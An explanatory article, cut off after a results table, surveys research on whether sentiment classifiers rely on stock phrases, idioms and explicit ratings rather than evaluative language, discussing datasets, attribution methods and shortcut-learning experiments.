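# Whether sentiment classifiers rely on stock phrases rather than evaluative language

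## What are stock phrases, idioms and evaluative language in a review?

A sentiment classifier is a program that labels a text, usually as positive or negative, according to its author's attitude. Film and product reviews are the standard material for building one, because most reviewers also leave a score, which supplies the correct label. Reviewers often use stock phrases, which are word sequences that recur nearly unchanged across texts, such as "waste of time", "hidden gem" and "highly recommended". A program that recognised enough of these phrases could label many reviews correctly without using any other evidence of what the reviewer thought. It is hard to establish whether trained classifiers work this way, mainly because so many stock phrases are themselves sincere judgements.

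### How a classifier learns its labels

Most current classifiers are neural networks: large stacks of simple arithmetic operations whose numerical settings, the weights, come from examples and not from hand-written rules. For each text the network produces one raw score per label, called a logit. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities. With two labels it reduces to

P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^−(z₊ − z₋)),

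where z₊ is the logit for positive and z₋ the logit for negative.

Training compares these probabilities with the true label. *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) uses the usual penalty, cross-entropy. For a single text, this is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. The penalty is about 0.11 if that probability was 90%, and about 2.3 if it was 10%. An optimisation procedure adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this across the whole dataset.

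The penalty doesn't depend on how the network computed its probability. Two networks that both give "negative" a probability of 95% receive the same penalty, even if one relied on the phrase "waste of time" and the other tracked the reviewer's whole argument.

Classifiers differ in how much of a text's structure they can use. In *Sentiment analysis is not solved! Assessing and probing sentiment classification*, Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019) trained a range of classifiers on the same data. The simplest was a bag-of-words model, which uses the words of a sentence but not their order. They also trained a BiLSTM, a network that processes a sentence word by word in both directions. The most accurate was BERT, a transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) that its developers had first trained to fill in missing words in general text. Barnes and colleagues then trained it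 further on sentiment labels, a step called fine-tuning.

### Three datasets

Socher and colleagues built the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) from 11,855 sentences in film reviews. A parser split each sentence into nested phrases, 215,154 in all, and three people rated each phrase on a slider from very negative to very positive. For the common two-label version, researchers merge the positive grades into one label and the negative grades into another, and drop the neutral sentences, which leaves 6,920 sentences for training, 872 for development and 1,821 for testing, according to *Assessing State-of-the-Art Sentiment Models on State-of-the-Art Sentiment Datasets* (2017).

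The raters saw the phrases in random order, without the surrounding sentence. SST labels therefore reflect how a reader interprets the words, whereas the labels in the older collection of snippets behind SST came from the reviewer's overall verdict. If a sentence denies that a film is a waste of time, the stock phrase "waste of time" still gets its own rating, presumably a negative one. A network trained on all the phrases learns from that rating and from the rating of the full sentence, so it is trained on both the polarity of the wording and the way context changes it.

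*Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis* (Maas, Daly and colleagues, 2011) introduced the IMDB dataset, which consists of 50,000 whole film reviews, half for training and half for testing. According to the README, *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, reviews that score 4 out of 10 or lower count as negative and those that score 7 or higher count as positive; reviews in between are excluded. No film has more than 30 reviews, and the training and test sets cover different films, so a classifier gains little by memorising the names of particular actors or characters. It can still rely on phrases that reviewers apply to any film.

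The Yelp data come from *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (Zhang, Zhao and LeCun, 2015). The polarity dataset has 560,000 training and 38,000 test reviews of restaurants, doctors and other businesses. Reviews with one or two stars count as negative. The paper lists the positive class as three and four stars, but this is apparently a mistake, since *On the rate of convergence of a classifier based on a Transformer* (2021) lists it as four and five.

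Zhang and colleagues also built a classifier that used only counts of the 500,000 most frequent sequences of one to five words. It mislabelled 4.36% of the Yelp test reviews, compared with 7.76% for counts of single words, 5.26% for an LSTM, which processes the words in order, and at least 4.60% for each of their convolutional networks. On a much larger set of Amazon reviews, with 3.6 million for training, the sequence counts did worse than the best network, mislabelling 7.98% of reviews compared with 4.93%.

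So on Yelp, a program that cannot relate distant parts of a review can still label more than 95% of reviews correctly. This is evidence about the data, but it does not show whether the networks reached their similar scores in similar ways. Not all the useful sequences are stock phrases, since "not good" and "did not like" also fit within five words.

### Evaluation and formula in linguistics

Linguists have mostly studied evaluation and fixed wording as separate subjects. The best-known account of evaluation is appraisal theory, which Martin and White set out in full in *The Language of Evaluation*. It divides the ways a writer can approve or disapprove into "attitude", "engagement" and "graduation". Attitude covers feelings ("I was bored"), verdicts on people's conduct ("the director got lazy") and verdicts on things ("a dull script"). Engagement is the position a writer takes towards a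 claim, such as endorsing a verdict, denying it or reporting it as somebody else's. Graduation strengthens or weakens an evaluation, as in "unbearably dull" or "slightly dull".

Evaluative language here means any wording, fixed or freshly composed, that expresses an author's approval or disapproval. Some of it is indirect. "It had a pool", an example from Barnes and colleagues, states a fact about a hotel, but most readers will take it as favourable.

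Wray (2002) argued in *Formulaic language and the lexicon* that a considerable part of everyday language is formulaic, and that people seem to store it in fixed or semi-fixed chunks. Wray and Perkins had earlier defined a formulaic sequence as one that is, or appears to be, "prefabricated", meaning that the speaker retrieves it whole from memory instead of building it by grammar (quoted in Orlik, 2017). Nobody can observe a reviewer's memory from a review, so the working definition of a stock phrase relies on recurrence across texts.

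Neither definition of formula refers to sincerity, so a reviewer can recall "waste of time" as a whole phrase and still mean it.

### Four kinds of phrase

Phrases that might help or mislead a classifier fall into four kinds, depending on where their polarity (positive or negative value) comes from.

| Kind | Examples | Source of the polarity |
|---|---|---|
| Idiom | "over the moon", "spot on", "not my cup of tea" | Convention; the separate words do not supply it |
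| Formulaic evaluation | "waste of time", "highly recommended" | Largely the words themselves |
| Neutral formula | "based on a true story", "I went there last week" | None; at most a statistical link with a label |
| Explicit rating | "4/10", "two stars" | Position on a scale |

Idioms are exceptions to compositionality. In *Recursive Neural Networks with Bottlenecks Diagnose (Non-)Compositionality*, Dankers and Titov (2023) define compositionality strictly: the meaning of the whole is determined by the individual meanings of its parts and how they combine. Applied to sentiment, this means that the polarities of the parts determine the polarity of the sentence. Dankers and Titov call sentiment "quasi-compositional" because this rule often holds but sometimes fails. One of their examples is "drop dead gorgeous", which is high praise even though "drop dead" alone is an insult. A classifier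 has to learn such a phrase as a unit or from very similar uses, so it is not a fault to get an idiom right by recognising its wording. How often classifiers do this is a separate empirical question.

Fixed wording and unpredictable meaning often go together, but they need not. Farahmand (2019), in *A Multivariate Model for Representing Semantic Non-Compositionality*, lists three marks of a phrase such as "soap opera": its meaning does not follow from its words, the words occur together unusually often, and synonyms cannot replace them. He measures the last property for two-word compounds with a ratio,

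log [ p(w₁w₂) / pₘ(w₁w₂) ],

where p(w₁w₂) is the probability of the compound and pₘ(w₁w₂) is the summed probability of variants that swap the first word for one of its five nearest neighbours in meaning, such as "climate forecast" for "weather forecast". A high value means that writers keep to one wording. Farahmand tested noun compounds only, but the same reasoning carries over to reviews. "Waste of time" is surely far more common than "waste of hours" or "squandering of time", and still anyone who knows the three words can work out what it means.

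"Waste of time" is therefore both a stock phrase and an evaluation. A classifier might give it enormous weight because it has merely memorised the string, or because it has learned to recognise disapproval, which the phrase expresses about as plainly as English allows. A list of influential phrases does not distinguish between these explanations if most of its entries are formulaic evaluations that reviewers meant.

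Some stock phrases, such as "based on a true story", don't judge the film. If reviews containing that phrase happened to be mostly positive in the training data, it would be a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in that data but is not what the task is meant to measure. Weight on such a phrase is better evidence of shallow processing than weight on "waste of time", which does express a judgment. The boundary between neutral and evaluative phrases is not sharp, though, because a phrase like "I asked for the manager" reports an event but nearly always implies a complaint.

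Explicit ratings come closest to stating the label. Barnes and colleagues class "10/10 overall" under world knowledge because a reader has to know how the scale works. In IMDB, the reviewer's score determines the label, so a "4/10" in the text reveals the label unless the reviewer changed their mind about the score. A classifier can use that rating and ignore everything the reviewer says about the film. The rating is relevant to the reviewer's attitude, but high accuracy on such reviews is little evidence that the classifier can process the prose.

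### What reliance on a phrase means

A classifier relies on a phrase, in the sense at issue, if its prediction follows the wording even when the author's judgement differs. Reviews offer several ways for the two to part:

- Denial: "I expected a waste of time and got nothing of the kind."
- Quotation: "My brother called it a waste of time. He slept through the best part."
- Literal use: "In the last scene the capsule passes over the moon."
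- Reference to another film: "The sequel was a waste of time, but this one I could watch every year."

In terms of appraisal theory, the denial, the quotation and the remark about the sequel all contain attitude, but engagement or the choice of target keeps it from being a verdict on the film under review. The capsule sentence contains no attitude. A classifier that labels all four reviews by the phrase's usual polarity is relying on the phrase.

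Ordinary training data do little to stop a network from ignoring negation. Barnes and colleagues hand-checked a modest sample of sentences containing a negation to see whether it applied to the evaluative words. It did not in 80% of the sentences that classifiers labelled correctly, compared with 25% of those they got wrong. They suggest that classifiers learn to ignore most negations. If so, classifiers will do well as long as most negations don't affect the evaluative words, but will fail when a reviewer negates a stock phrase. The study looked at negation in general, not at stock phrases in particular.

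Classifiers can rely on stock phrases to different degrees. The words "waste of time" in "not a waste of time" may lower a positive score without changing the label to negative, and a long review usually contains other evidence that outweighs a single phrase. Researchers estimate the size of the effect by comparing pairs of texts that share a phrase but differ in judgement, or that express the same judgement with different phrases.

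### The parts of a network

To say where in a classifier a phrase has its effect, researchers use a small vocabulary of components.

A neuron computes a single number, its activation, by applying a simple function to a weighted sum of its inputs. A layer is a set of neurons that run at the same stage, and its outputs become the inputs of the next layer.

A filter in a convolutional network slides along the text and scores each short window of words. The networks in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (2018) had filters two, three and four words wide. Many stock phrases are the same length, so a single filter could in principle match the whole phrase "waste of time".

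Transformers such as BERT have attention heads instead. For each position in the text, a head assigns a weight to every position it can access, then combines information from those positions in proportion to the weights. A head can therefore carry information from "not" to "waste", or from the end of a phrase to the position the network uses to make its prediction.

The residual stream is the running list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each position. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output to it, so the final state at a position is a sum of contributions from all earlier components. This lets researchers ask how much one head or layer contributed.

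The logit difference is the raw score for the positive label minus the raw score for the negative label, z₊ − z₋ in the formula above. A difference of 0 corresponds to a 50% probability of the positive label, 2 to about 88%, 4 to about 98% and 6 to about 99.8%. Researchers often prefer the logit difference to the probability, which changes little once a classifier is confident. If deleting a phrase lowers the logit difference by a third, from 6 to 4, the probability falls by less than two percentage points.

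### Correlation, response and dependence

Discussions of stock phrases often run together three claims that need different evidence.

A researcher can establish that a phrase correlates with a label by counting its occurrences in the data, before any classifier exists. For example, the IMDB download includes a file with the expected rating for each word in its vocabulary, which *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0* recommends as a guide to a word's average polarity. A classifier could use such a correlation as a shortcut, but the correlation does not show that a given network did so.

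A researcher can run many texts through a classifier and find, for example, that one neuron is strongly active whenever "waste of time" appears. This doesn't show that the classifier's output depends on that neuron, because later layers may not use it or other neurons may carry the same information. The neuron may also be active for every kind of disapproval, which a researcher who tested only stock phrases would miss.

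The claim that the prediction depends on the phrase is causal, so testing it requires an intervention. The researcher changes the phrase, or switches off the component that responds to it, and measures the change in the logit difference. Dependence is necessary for reliance but not sufficient, because a prediction should depend on the words an author uses to state a verdict. For example, if the whole review reads "Waste of time", deleting the phrase leaves any classifier with no text to classify.

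## Which phrases do trained sentiment classifiers treat as decisive?

In an early experiment, Murdoch and Szlam (2017, *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*) scored words in reviews by their contribution to a trained LSTM's prediction and collected the phrases with the highest average scores. They then measured how accurately they could label reviews using only those phrases.

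### From word scores to a list of phrases

An LSTM keeps a running memory, called the cell state, c. At word j it updates this memory and computes an output, h:

cⱼ = fⱼ ⊙ cⱼ₋₁ + iⱼ ⊙ gⱼ

hⱼ = oⱼ ⊙ tanh(cⱼ)

Here g is new content, which depends on the current word and the previous output. The gates f, i and o are lists of numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much old memory the network keeps, how much new content it adds, and how much of the memory reaches the output. The sign ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. After the last word, n, the logit for the positive label is W₊hₙ, where W₊ is that label's list of weights.

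Murdoch and Szlam divided this logit among the words. Each word changes tanh(c) by some amount, and the changes add up to its final value, so word j gets the factor

β₊ⱼ = exp[ W₊ ( oₙ ⊙ (tanh(cⱼ) − tanh(cⱼ₋₁)) ) ],

and a matching factor β₋ⱼ for the negative label. The product of the β₊ factors over the whole text is exactly exp(W₊hₙ), which is the quantity that softmax turns into a probability. A factor above 1 raises the label's score and a factor below 1 lowers it.

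These factors gave many false positives, because they don't allow for what the network forgets between word j and the end of the text. Murdoch and Szlam therefore tried a variant, cell decomposition, which first computes how much of each word's contribution survives:

eⱼ = fₙ ⊙ … ⊙ fⱼ₊₁ ⊙ iⱼ ⊙ gⱼ.

The surviving contributions add up to the final memory cₙ. The new factors use the same formula as before, with e₁ + … + eⱼ in place of cⱼ. Both sets of factors have the same product but give individual words different scores, so a split that multiplies exactly to the total does not necessarily score each word correctly.

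To score a phrase, they multiplied the factors of its words at each place where it occurred, averaged the products over all occurrences, and compared the two labels:

S₊(phrase) = average of the β₊ products / average of the β₋ products.

The negative score S₋ is 1/S₊, and the phrase is assigned to whichever label has the higher score. For example, if "waste of time" multiplied the negative label's score by 6 on average and the positive label's by 0.5, its S₋ would be 12.

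There are too many possible phrases to score, so Murdoch and Szlam considered only runs of consecutive words with factors above 1.1, which gave them patterns of one to five words. Their string-matching classifier searches the review for each phrase on the ranked list, in order, and returns the label of the first one it finds.

### How much the list explains

The top positive phrases for Yelp included "hidden gem", "highly recommended!" and "love love love this place". The top negative phrases included "won't be back", "worst customer service ever" and "not worth the money". For SST, the positive phrases included "well worth your time" and "pleasure to watch", and the negative phrases included "waste of time", "bad acting" and "tries too hard to be".

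Most of these are formulaic evaluations. A few, such as "the whole family" (positive) and "fart jokes" (negative), contain no explicit evaluation and are more likely to be shortcuts. Murdoch and Szlam printed only a selection of their top patterns, so it isn't possible to estimate how common such phrases were.

The string-matching classifier using the cell-decomposition scores labelled 86.5% of Yelp test reviews correctly, compared with 95.3% for the LSTM. On SST, the figures were 76.2% and 87.3%. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time, so matching a single phrase per review achieved roughly four fifths of the LSTM's improvement over guessing on Yelp and 70% of it on SST.

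These figures measure agreement with the true labels, not with the LSTM. On Yelp, the two classifiers could have agreed on as few as 81.8% of reviews, if they never misclassified the same review, or as many as 91.2%, if the phrase list misclassified every review the LSTM did. On SST, the range is 63.5% to 88.9%.

Even near-perfect agreement would not show that the LSTM works by matching phrases, because reviews contain so much redundant evidence that very different procedures produce the same labels. Word counts did better than the phrase list on both datasets. A bag-of-words model scored 82.6% on SST, and the single-word counts in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* scored 92.2% on Yelp.

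Murdoch and Szlam also printed sentences that the LSTM labelled correctly and the phrase list did not. The list counted "gets the job done" as positive, but the phrase came from a lukewarm review that called the film "a sleepy afternoon rental". "Is a great" matched a sentence about a great subject that Hollywood had squandered. "Witty dialogue" matched a complaint about how a production had treated a witty classic. The LSTM did not simply follow the phrase's usual polarity in these sentences, so it must have used something else in the text. The examples include only sentences that the LSTM labelled correctly, so they can't be used to estimate how often a phrase misled it.

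### Removing words

The effect of a word can also be measured by taking it out. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, trained three recurrent networks on SST's five-grade labels and erased words from the test sentences one at a time. They scored a word by the relative change in the cross-entropy penalty, L:

I(word) = average of [ L(without the word) − L(with it) ] / L(with it),

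taken over the test texts that contain the word. (The formula in the paper has the opposite sign, but this version matches the scores in its tables.)

The highest-scoring word for a bidirectional LSTM was "masterpiece", at 104, followed by "sweetest" at 47 and "dreadful" at 44. "Waste" scored 4.6. A word can score above 100 even if erasing it leaves the predicted label unchanged. For example, if erasing a word lowers the probability of the correct label from 99.9% to 90%, the penalty rises from about 0.001 to 0.105, which gives a score of about 104.

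The negative scores are more directly relevant to reliance, because removing the words that received them improved the prediction. Examples include "skip" in advice to skip work to see a film, "enjoying" in "i should be enjoying this", and "happy" in a strongly negative review that mentioned a "happy ending". In each case the network gave some weight to the word's usual polarity, although the reviewer's judgement was different. Li and colleagues listed the worst cases, so the examples show that this happens but not how often.

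To move from words to longer passages, Li and colleagues looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the predicted label. Checking every combination is impractical, so they trained a second network to choose the deletions. Its reward was 1/|D| if removing |D| words changed the label and zero otherwise, minus a penalty for switching between keeping and deleting neighbouring words. On hotel reviews, the procedure picked out phrases about the relevant aspect, such as the rooms or the service.

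The penalty for switching biases the second network toward deleting unbroken phrases, so the finding that phrases were decisive is partly a result of the search method. The classifiers were also weak. The bidirectional LSTM predicted the correct room score out of five in only 29.8% of reviews, compared with 42.0% for a standard model based on single words.

Erasing a phrase can establish that a prediction depends on it, but can also miss that dependence. If a review contains both "waste of time" and "avoid at all costs", removing either one may change the prediction little because the other is still there. A text with a phrase removed is also unlike anything in the network's training data, so some of the change in the prediction may come from the damage to the sentence.

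LIME makes hundreds or thousands of copies of a text, masks or deletes a random subset of words in each, and records the classifier's output. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which words are present, giving more weight to copies close to the original. Each word's coefficient is its score. Because the model is linear, it gives each word one fixed contribution, even if the word affects the classifier's output only when it appears next to another word.

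Integrated gradients doesn't delete anything. It starts from a blank input b, such as a row of mask symbols, and moves in m small steps to the actual text x. At each step it computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the output f changes as the numbers representing a word change. The score of word i is

(xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵢ f( b + (k/m)(x − b) ).

Averaging the gradient along the path helps because a confident classifier's output may be almost flat at the text itself, so even an important word would have a gradient close to zero there.

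### Scoring a phrase as a unit

All these scores are for individual words. The usual way to score a phrase is to add or multiply the scores of its words, but "used to be my favorite" is negative even though "favorite" is positive. *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) introduced contextual decomposition to separate the phrase's sentiment from the word's.

For a chosen phrase, the method splits the LSTM's output at every word into two parts:

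hⱼ = aⱼ + bⱼ.

Part a comes from the phrase alone, and part b from everything that involves other words. At the end of the text, Waₙ is the phrase's contribution to the logits.

An LSTM multiplies gates by contents, and both may depend on the phrase and on its context. Splitting the output into a and b starts with expanding this product into four kinds of term: phrase times phrase, phrase times context, context times phrase and context times context. The phrase times phrase terms go into a, together with products of the phrase and the network's fixed offsets. The remaining terms go into b.

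The squeezing functions need separate treatment, because tanh(y + z) is not tanh(y) + tanh(z). Murdoch and colleagues gave each input the average of what it adds when it comes first and when it comes last:

share of y = ½ [ tanh(y) + tanh(y + z) − tanh(z) ].

If y and z are both 1, each gets a share of 0.482, and together they make up tanh(2), or 0.964.

On a Yelp review containing "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition gave "my favorite" a strongly positive score and "used to be" a strongly negative one. Cell decomposition, integrated gradients, single-word erasure and a plain gradient score all scored "favorite" as neutral or negative.

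Murdoch and colleagues then searched SST for reviews in which a phrase making up one to two thirds of the text had the opposite polarity to the whole. They scored each method from 0 to 1 on how well it separated the positive phrases from the negative ones. Contextual decomposition scored 0.74, the plain gradient 0.61, erasure 0.58 and integrated gradients 0.33. Cell decomposition scored 0 and tended to rate negative phrases higher than positive ones.

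That result casts doubt on the 2017 phrase list, which used cell decomposition. A word's score in a mixed review evidently includes much of its context, probably because the content an LSTM adds at each word depends on its output so far. "Hidden gem" may therefore have a high average score partly because people write it in favourable reviews.

Contextual decomposition is not necessarily the only correct way to score a phrase. In "not a waste of time", the words "waste of time" may contribute strongly negative sentiment by themselves, while their effect on the final prediction, given the "not", may be small or even positive. Both can be true of a classifier that handles the sentence well. To diagnose reliance on stock phrases, a researcher needs to know whether the network combines the phrase correctly with its context.

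Murdoch and colleagues tested this for negation by calculating

interaction = score(whole phrase) − score(negation) − score(negated part).

The interactions were mostly positive for phrases such as "isn't a bad film" and mostly negative for phrases such as "isn't very interesting", with a clear gap between the two groups. So this LSTM had learned something about how negation changes the phrase that follows. It also represented differently worded phrases similarly. The nearest neighbours of "not bad" included "never dull" and "never fails". A lookup table of fixed strings would not produce such similarities, although this evidence comes from only a handful of printed examples.

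According to *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020), contextual decomposition only approximates a phrase's effect on the label, because words interact nonlinearly and the method has to divide credit between the phrase and the interaction.

### Testing the methods on planted shortcuts

It's hard to tell whether an attribution method has found the words a trained network depends on, because nobody knows in advance which words those are. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) got around this by adding known shortcuts to the training data for the network to learn.

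Bastings and colleagues copied some of the training texts, inserted made-up tokens that weren't in the original data, and set the labels according to those tokens. The altered copies made the dataset 20% larger. In the simplest version, one token determined the label. In the "ordered pair" version, the label was negative if token A came before token B and positive if B came first. They also scattered single tokens from the pairs through ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that neither token was informative by itself.

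Next they checked that the networks had learned the rule. Networks trained on the mixed data correctly labelled at least 99.7% of new texts containing the shortcut, while networks trained only on the original data got 50%. The planted tokens therefore had to be the most important ones. The table shows the proportion of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top.

| Method | BERT, one token (SST) | BERT, ordered pair (SST) | BERT, ordered pair (IMDB) | LSTM, one token (SST) | LSTM, ordered pair (SST) | LSTM, ordered pair (IMDB) |
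|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

No method did well in every test. The length of the gradient recovered almost every planted token in BERT, but only about half of the tokens in two-token shortcuts in the LSTM. Recovering half can mean that the method consistently ranks one token of the pair at the top and the other low. Someone looking for stock phrases would then see "waste" highlighted but not see that "of time" mattered too.

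The results for integrated gradients also depended heavily on the choice of blank. In BERT on SST, the method found 29% of the single planted tokens when the blank was made of zeros and 71% when it was made of mask symbols. Murdoch and colleagues used rows of full stops, after much experimentation, so integrated gradients may have performed poorly in their comparison partly because of that choice.

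The length of a gradient has no sign, so it can't show which label a word supports. The planted tokens were also easier to find than real stock phrases because they predicted the label perfectly and had no other meaning, whereas "time" appears in all kinds of reviews and "waste of time" usually comes with other criticism. Bastings and colleagues ran each configuration once, on an LSTM and a BERT model, and they caution that results may differ for networks of other sizes and designs. Newer methods for transformers, such as Head-based Token Attribution, use the attention heads to score words.

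### The phrase or its words

A high score for "waste of time" may come entirely from "waste", in which case the classifier is relying on that word rather than the phrase. One way to test this is to scramble the word order, which breaks up phrases but keeps every word.

In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned three transformers, BERT and its relatives RoBERTa and ALBERT, on SST-2, the two-label version of SST. They selected sentences that the classifiers labelled correctly, half positive and half negative, and shuffled the words at random. The classifiers still labelled 84.04% of the shuffled sentences correctly. The figure was 88.35% when the researchers shuffled two-word chunks instead, and 90.56% with three-word chunks.

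Shuffling does destroy information that the same kinds of network can use. On a task that asks whether a sentence is grammatical, shuffling lowered accuracy from 100% to 50.69%, almost exactly chance. So the SST-2 classifiers could get most labels right from the words alone.

Pham and colleagues found that shuffling text in three-word chunks prevented about 40% of the errors caused by shuffling single words. Some of that gain may come from stock phrases, but the chunks also keep "not" next to the word it negates and leave fewer pieces to rearrange. The chunks were cut at fixed intervals, so most three-word phrases would still have been split. The experiment therefore does not directly measure how much intact stock phrases contribute.

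They also took the sentences that a RoBERTa classifier labelled correctly in all five shuffled versions and used LIME to find the most influential word in each. About 57% of these words appeared in a standard list of positive and negative words. When a listed word was positive, the sentence's label was always positive, and when it was negative, the label was negative 94.4% of the time.

From this they estimated that a single word could predict the label of at least 60% of the SST-2 development sentences. The direct evidence covers only about 37% of them, because about 65% were shuffle-proof and 57% of those had a top word in the list. LIME had also picked each word for supporting a prediction already known to be correct, so some of the agreement resulted from how the words were selected.

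Pham and colleagues argue that a system that truly understood language would reject scrambled sentences or perform at chance on them. That standard seems too strict for sentiment. SST-2 has no "reject" label, and a person who saw "thrilling", "performances", "film", "are" and "the" in any order would sensibly guess that the review was positive. A classifier that labels a scrambled sentence correctly may still use word order when the sentence is intact.

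A further experiment suggests that using word order does little to improve accuracy on SST-2. Pham and colleagues trained RoBERTa to detect sentences in which they had swapped two words, then fine-tuned it on sentiment. Its accuracy on scrambled SST-2 sentences fell from 84.26% to 76.97%, so it had become more sensitive to word order. Its average accuracy on normal sentences hardly changed, at 94.22% compared with 94.50%.

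Comparing word counts with sequence counts shows more directly what combinations of words add. Wang and Manning (2012), in *Baselines and bigrams*, found that adding pairs of neighbouring words consistently improved simple sentiment classifiers. On Yelp, classifiers using sequence counts made about 44% fewer mistakes than those using single-word counts. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Categorization* (2016) reports an error rate of 2.90% for its best convolutional network, about a third lower than the rate for sequence counts. Short combinations of words therefore carry information that single words lack, though not all of them are stock phrases.

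Explicit ratings are the clearest case in which the sequence itself matters, since "3", "out", "of" and "10" form a rating only when they appear together in that order. Bastings and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which BERT classifiers trained on IMDB had learned to ignore most of the remaining text when a review contained a pattern such as "3 out of 10" or "7 / 10".

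## Do classifiers judge idioms correctly?

A classifier should treat an idiom such as "over the moon" as a fixed phrase, because its polarity belongs to the whole phrase and can't be correctly composed word by word. Relying on stock phrases is usually a concern because the classifier may respond to the wording and ignore what the author thinks, but for idioms it is the correct behaviour.

To judge idioms correctly, a classifier needs to know the polarity of the whole phrase as an idiom and to recognise when the author uses it that way rather than literally. Most experiments have tested only whether classifiers know the polarity.

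### Do the words of an idiom predict its polarity?

An idiom's sentiment might be easier to predict from its words than its meaning is. It's hard to work out what "a blessing in disguise" or "add insult to injury" means from the words alone, but "blessing" is positive and "insult" is negative, and each idiom has the same polarity as that word. A classifier that only added up word polarities would label both correctly, so correct labels on idioms like these don't show that a classifier has learned them.

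Hwang and Hidey (2019), in *Confirming the Non-compositionality of Idioms for Sentiment Analysis*, tested whether idioms usually have the same sentiment as the words in them. They used 4,999 idioms from SLIDE, a lexicon in which at least ten crowd workers had rated each idiom as positive, negative or neutral. They then gave each idiom a second score based only on its words. They took each word's pleasantness rating from a dictionary, flipped its sign if the word came after "not", "no" or "never", and divided the sum of the ratings by the idiom's length.

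The word scores had almost no relation to the crowd's ratings. The rank correlation was −0.144 among idioms labelled positive, 0.012 among neutral ones and 0.007 among negative ones. These are weak tests, because idioms that share a label differ less in polarity than idioms in general. The group averages are more informative. Positive idioms had a lower average word score (−329) than negative ones (−275), whereas their average would be higher if sentiment were compositional.

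The word scores may be unreliable, though. Neutral idioms reportedly averaged −58 with a standard deviation of 18, yet the paper's two neutral examples, "word-for-word" and "let it be", scored −254 and −288. Faulty word scores would also fail to correlate with the crowd's ratings. The result is consistent with classifiers having to memorise idioms, but it doesn't establish how many idioms this applies to.

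### When the words disagree

A classifier that relies on word polarity can also misjudge ordinary phrases. In *Sentiment Composition of Words with Opposing Polarities*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2016) studied phrases that contain at least one positive and one negative word, such as "happy accident" and "couldn't stop smiling". They collected 311 two-word and 265 three-word phrases from about 11 million tweets.

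Annotators saw four words or phrases at a time and chose the most positive and the most negative. Each item's score, from −1 to 1, was the proportion of times they chose it as most positive minus the proportion of times they chose it as most negative. "Breaking" scored −0.500, "breaking free" scored 0.172, and "best winter break" scored 0.844.

Pham and colleagues estimated that a single word could predict the label of at least 60% of SST-2 sentences. Kiritchenko and Mohammad's phrases are a harder test of predicting sentiment from one word because the words in each phrase conflict in polarity. Taking the polarity of the most strongly polar word gave the right label for 66.9% of the two-word phrases and 69.8% of the three-word phrases. Always choosing the more common label would have been right for 56.6% and 60.8%, respectively.

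Grammar didn't consistently predict a phrase's polarity either. Of the 68 phrases with a negative adjective before a positive noun, 59% were negative. The adjective determines the polarity of "happy tears" but only strengthens the noun in "great loss". The one reliable pattern was a positive adverb before a negative adjective or verb, as in "incredibly slow". About 90% of these phrases were negative, but there were only 29 of them.

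Kiritchenko and Mohammad also trained classifiers on the phrases. Given each word's part of speech and exact sentiment score, a classifier labelled about 75% of the phrases correctly. When they added the words themselves as input, accuracy rose to 82.0% for two-word phrases and 81.3% for three-word phrases. The words therefore provide information that their polarities don't. Part of speech only roughly describes how words combine, so some of this gain may come from learning more about how they combine rather than from memorising exceptions.

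### Sentences that every classifier got wrong

To find out what good classifiers still got wrong, Barnes and colleagues trained four models on each of six datasets: film reviews, hotel reviews, product reviews, news, tweets and other short social media posts. The models were BERT, a BiLSTM, a bag-of-words model and ELMo, a network that builds on a language model trained on general text. The researchers kept the test sentences that all four misclassified.

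Barnes and colleagues judged that 277 of these 1,113 sentences were mislabeled in the original data, which left 836, or 11.7% of all test sentences. They annotated the errors for 18 phenomena, including negation, sarcasm, mixed opinions and idioms, and a sentence could have several annotations.

Idioms appeared in 132 of the errors, about 12% of 1,113 if the count includes the sentences with incorrect labels, as it seems to. The more common categories were sentences with no sentiment (214), mixed sentiment (185), non-standard spelling and hashtags (180), and "desirable elements", such as the hotel pool (144). The idioms ranged from "on a roll" and "spot on" to "pulling my hair out" and "can't act a lick". They were spread fairly evenly across the sentiment labels.

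All four classifiers mislabelled each of the 132 idiomatic sentences. Barnes and colleagues did not count how many idioms the classifiers handled well, so 132 cannot be converted into a failure rate. The idiom may also not have caused the error, since the same sentence could contain sarcasm or a misspelling. Some errors were small, because the film and hotel data distinguish strong from ordinary sentiment, and a classifier that labelled a very positive sentence as positive was counted as wrong.

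Barnes and colleagues thought classifiers were unlikely to learn idioms from labelled sentences because any one idiom seldom recurs, even in a training set of decent size. Idioms differ in this way from the phrases at the top of Murdoch and Szlam's lists. "Highly recommended" is common in reviews, so a network gets many chances to associate it with a label, whereas "can't act a lick" may not appear in the training data.

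### Does training on phrases help?

SST has ratings for the phrases inside each sentence, which could make idioms easier to learn. If the parser keeps "spot on" together as a phrase, a network can learn its polarity from the phrase's own rating instead of inferring it from a whole sentence. Barnes and colleagues therefore trained one BERT classifier on 8,544 SST sentences and another on 155,019 phrases, and tested both on the set of shared errors.

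| Category | Correct after training on sentences (%) | Correct after training on phrases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All sentences | 23.0 | 31.1 |
| Idioms | 13.7 | 23.1 |
| Negation | 23.9 | 38.6 |
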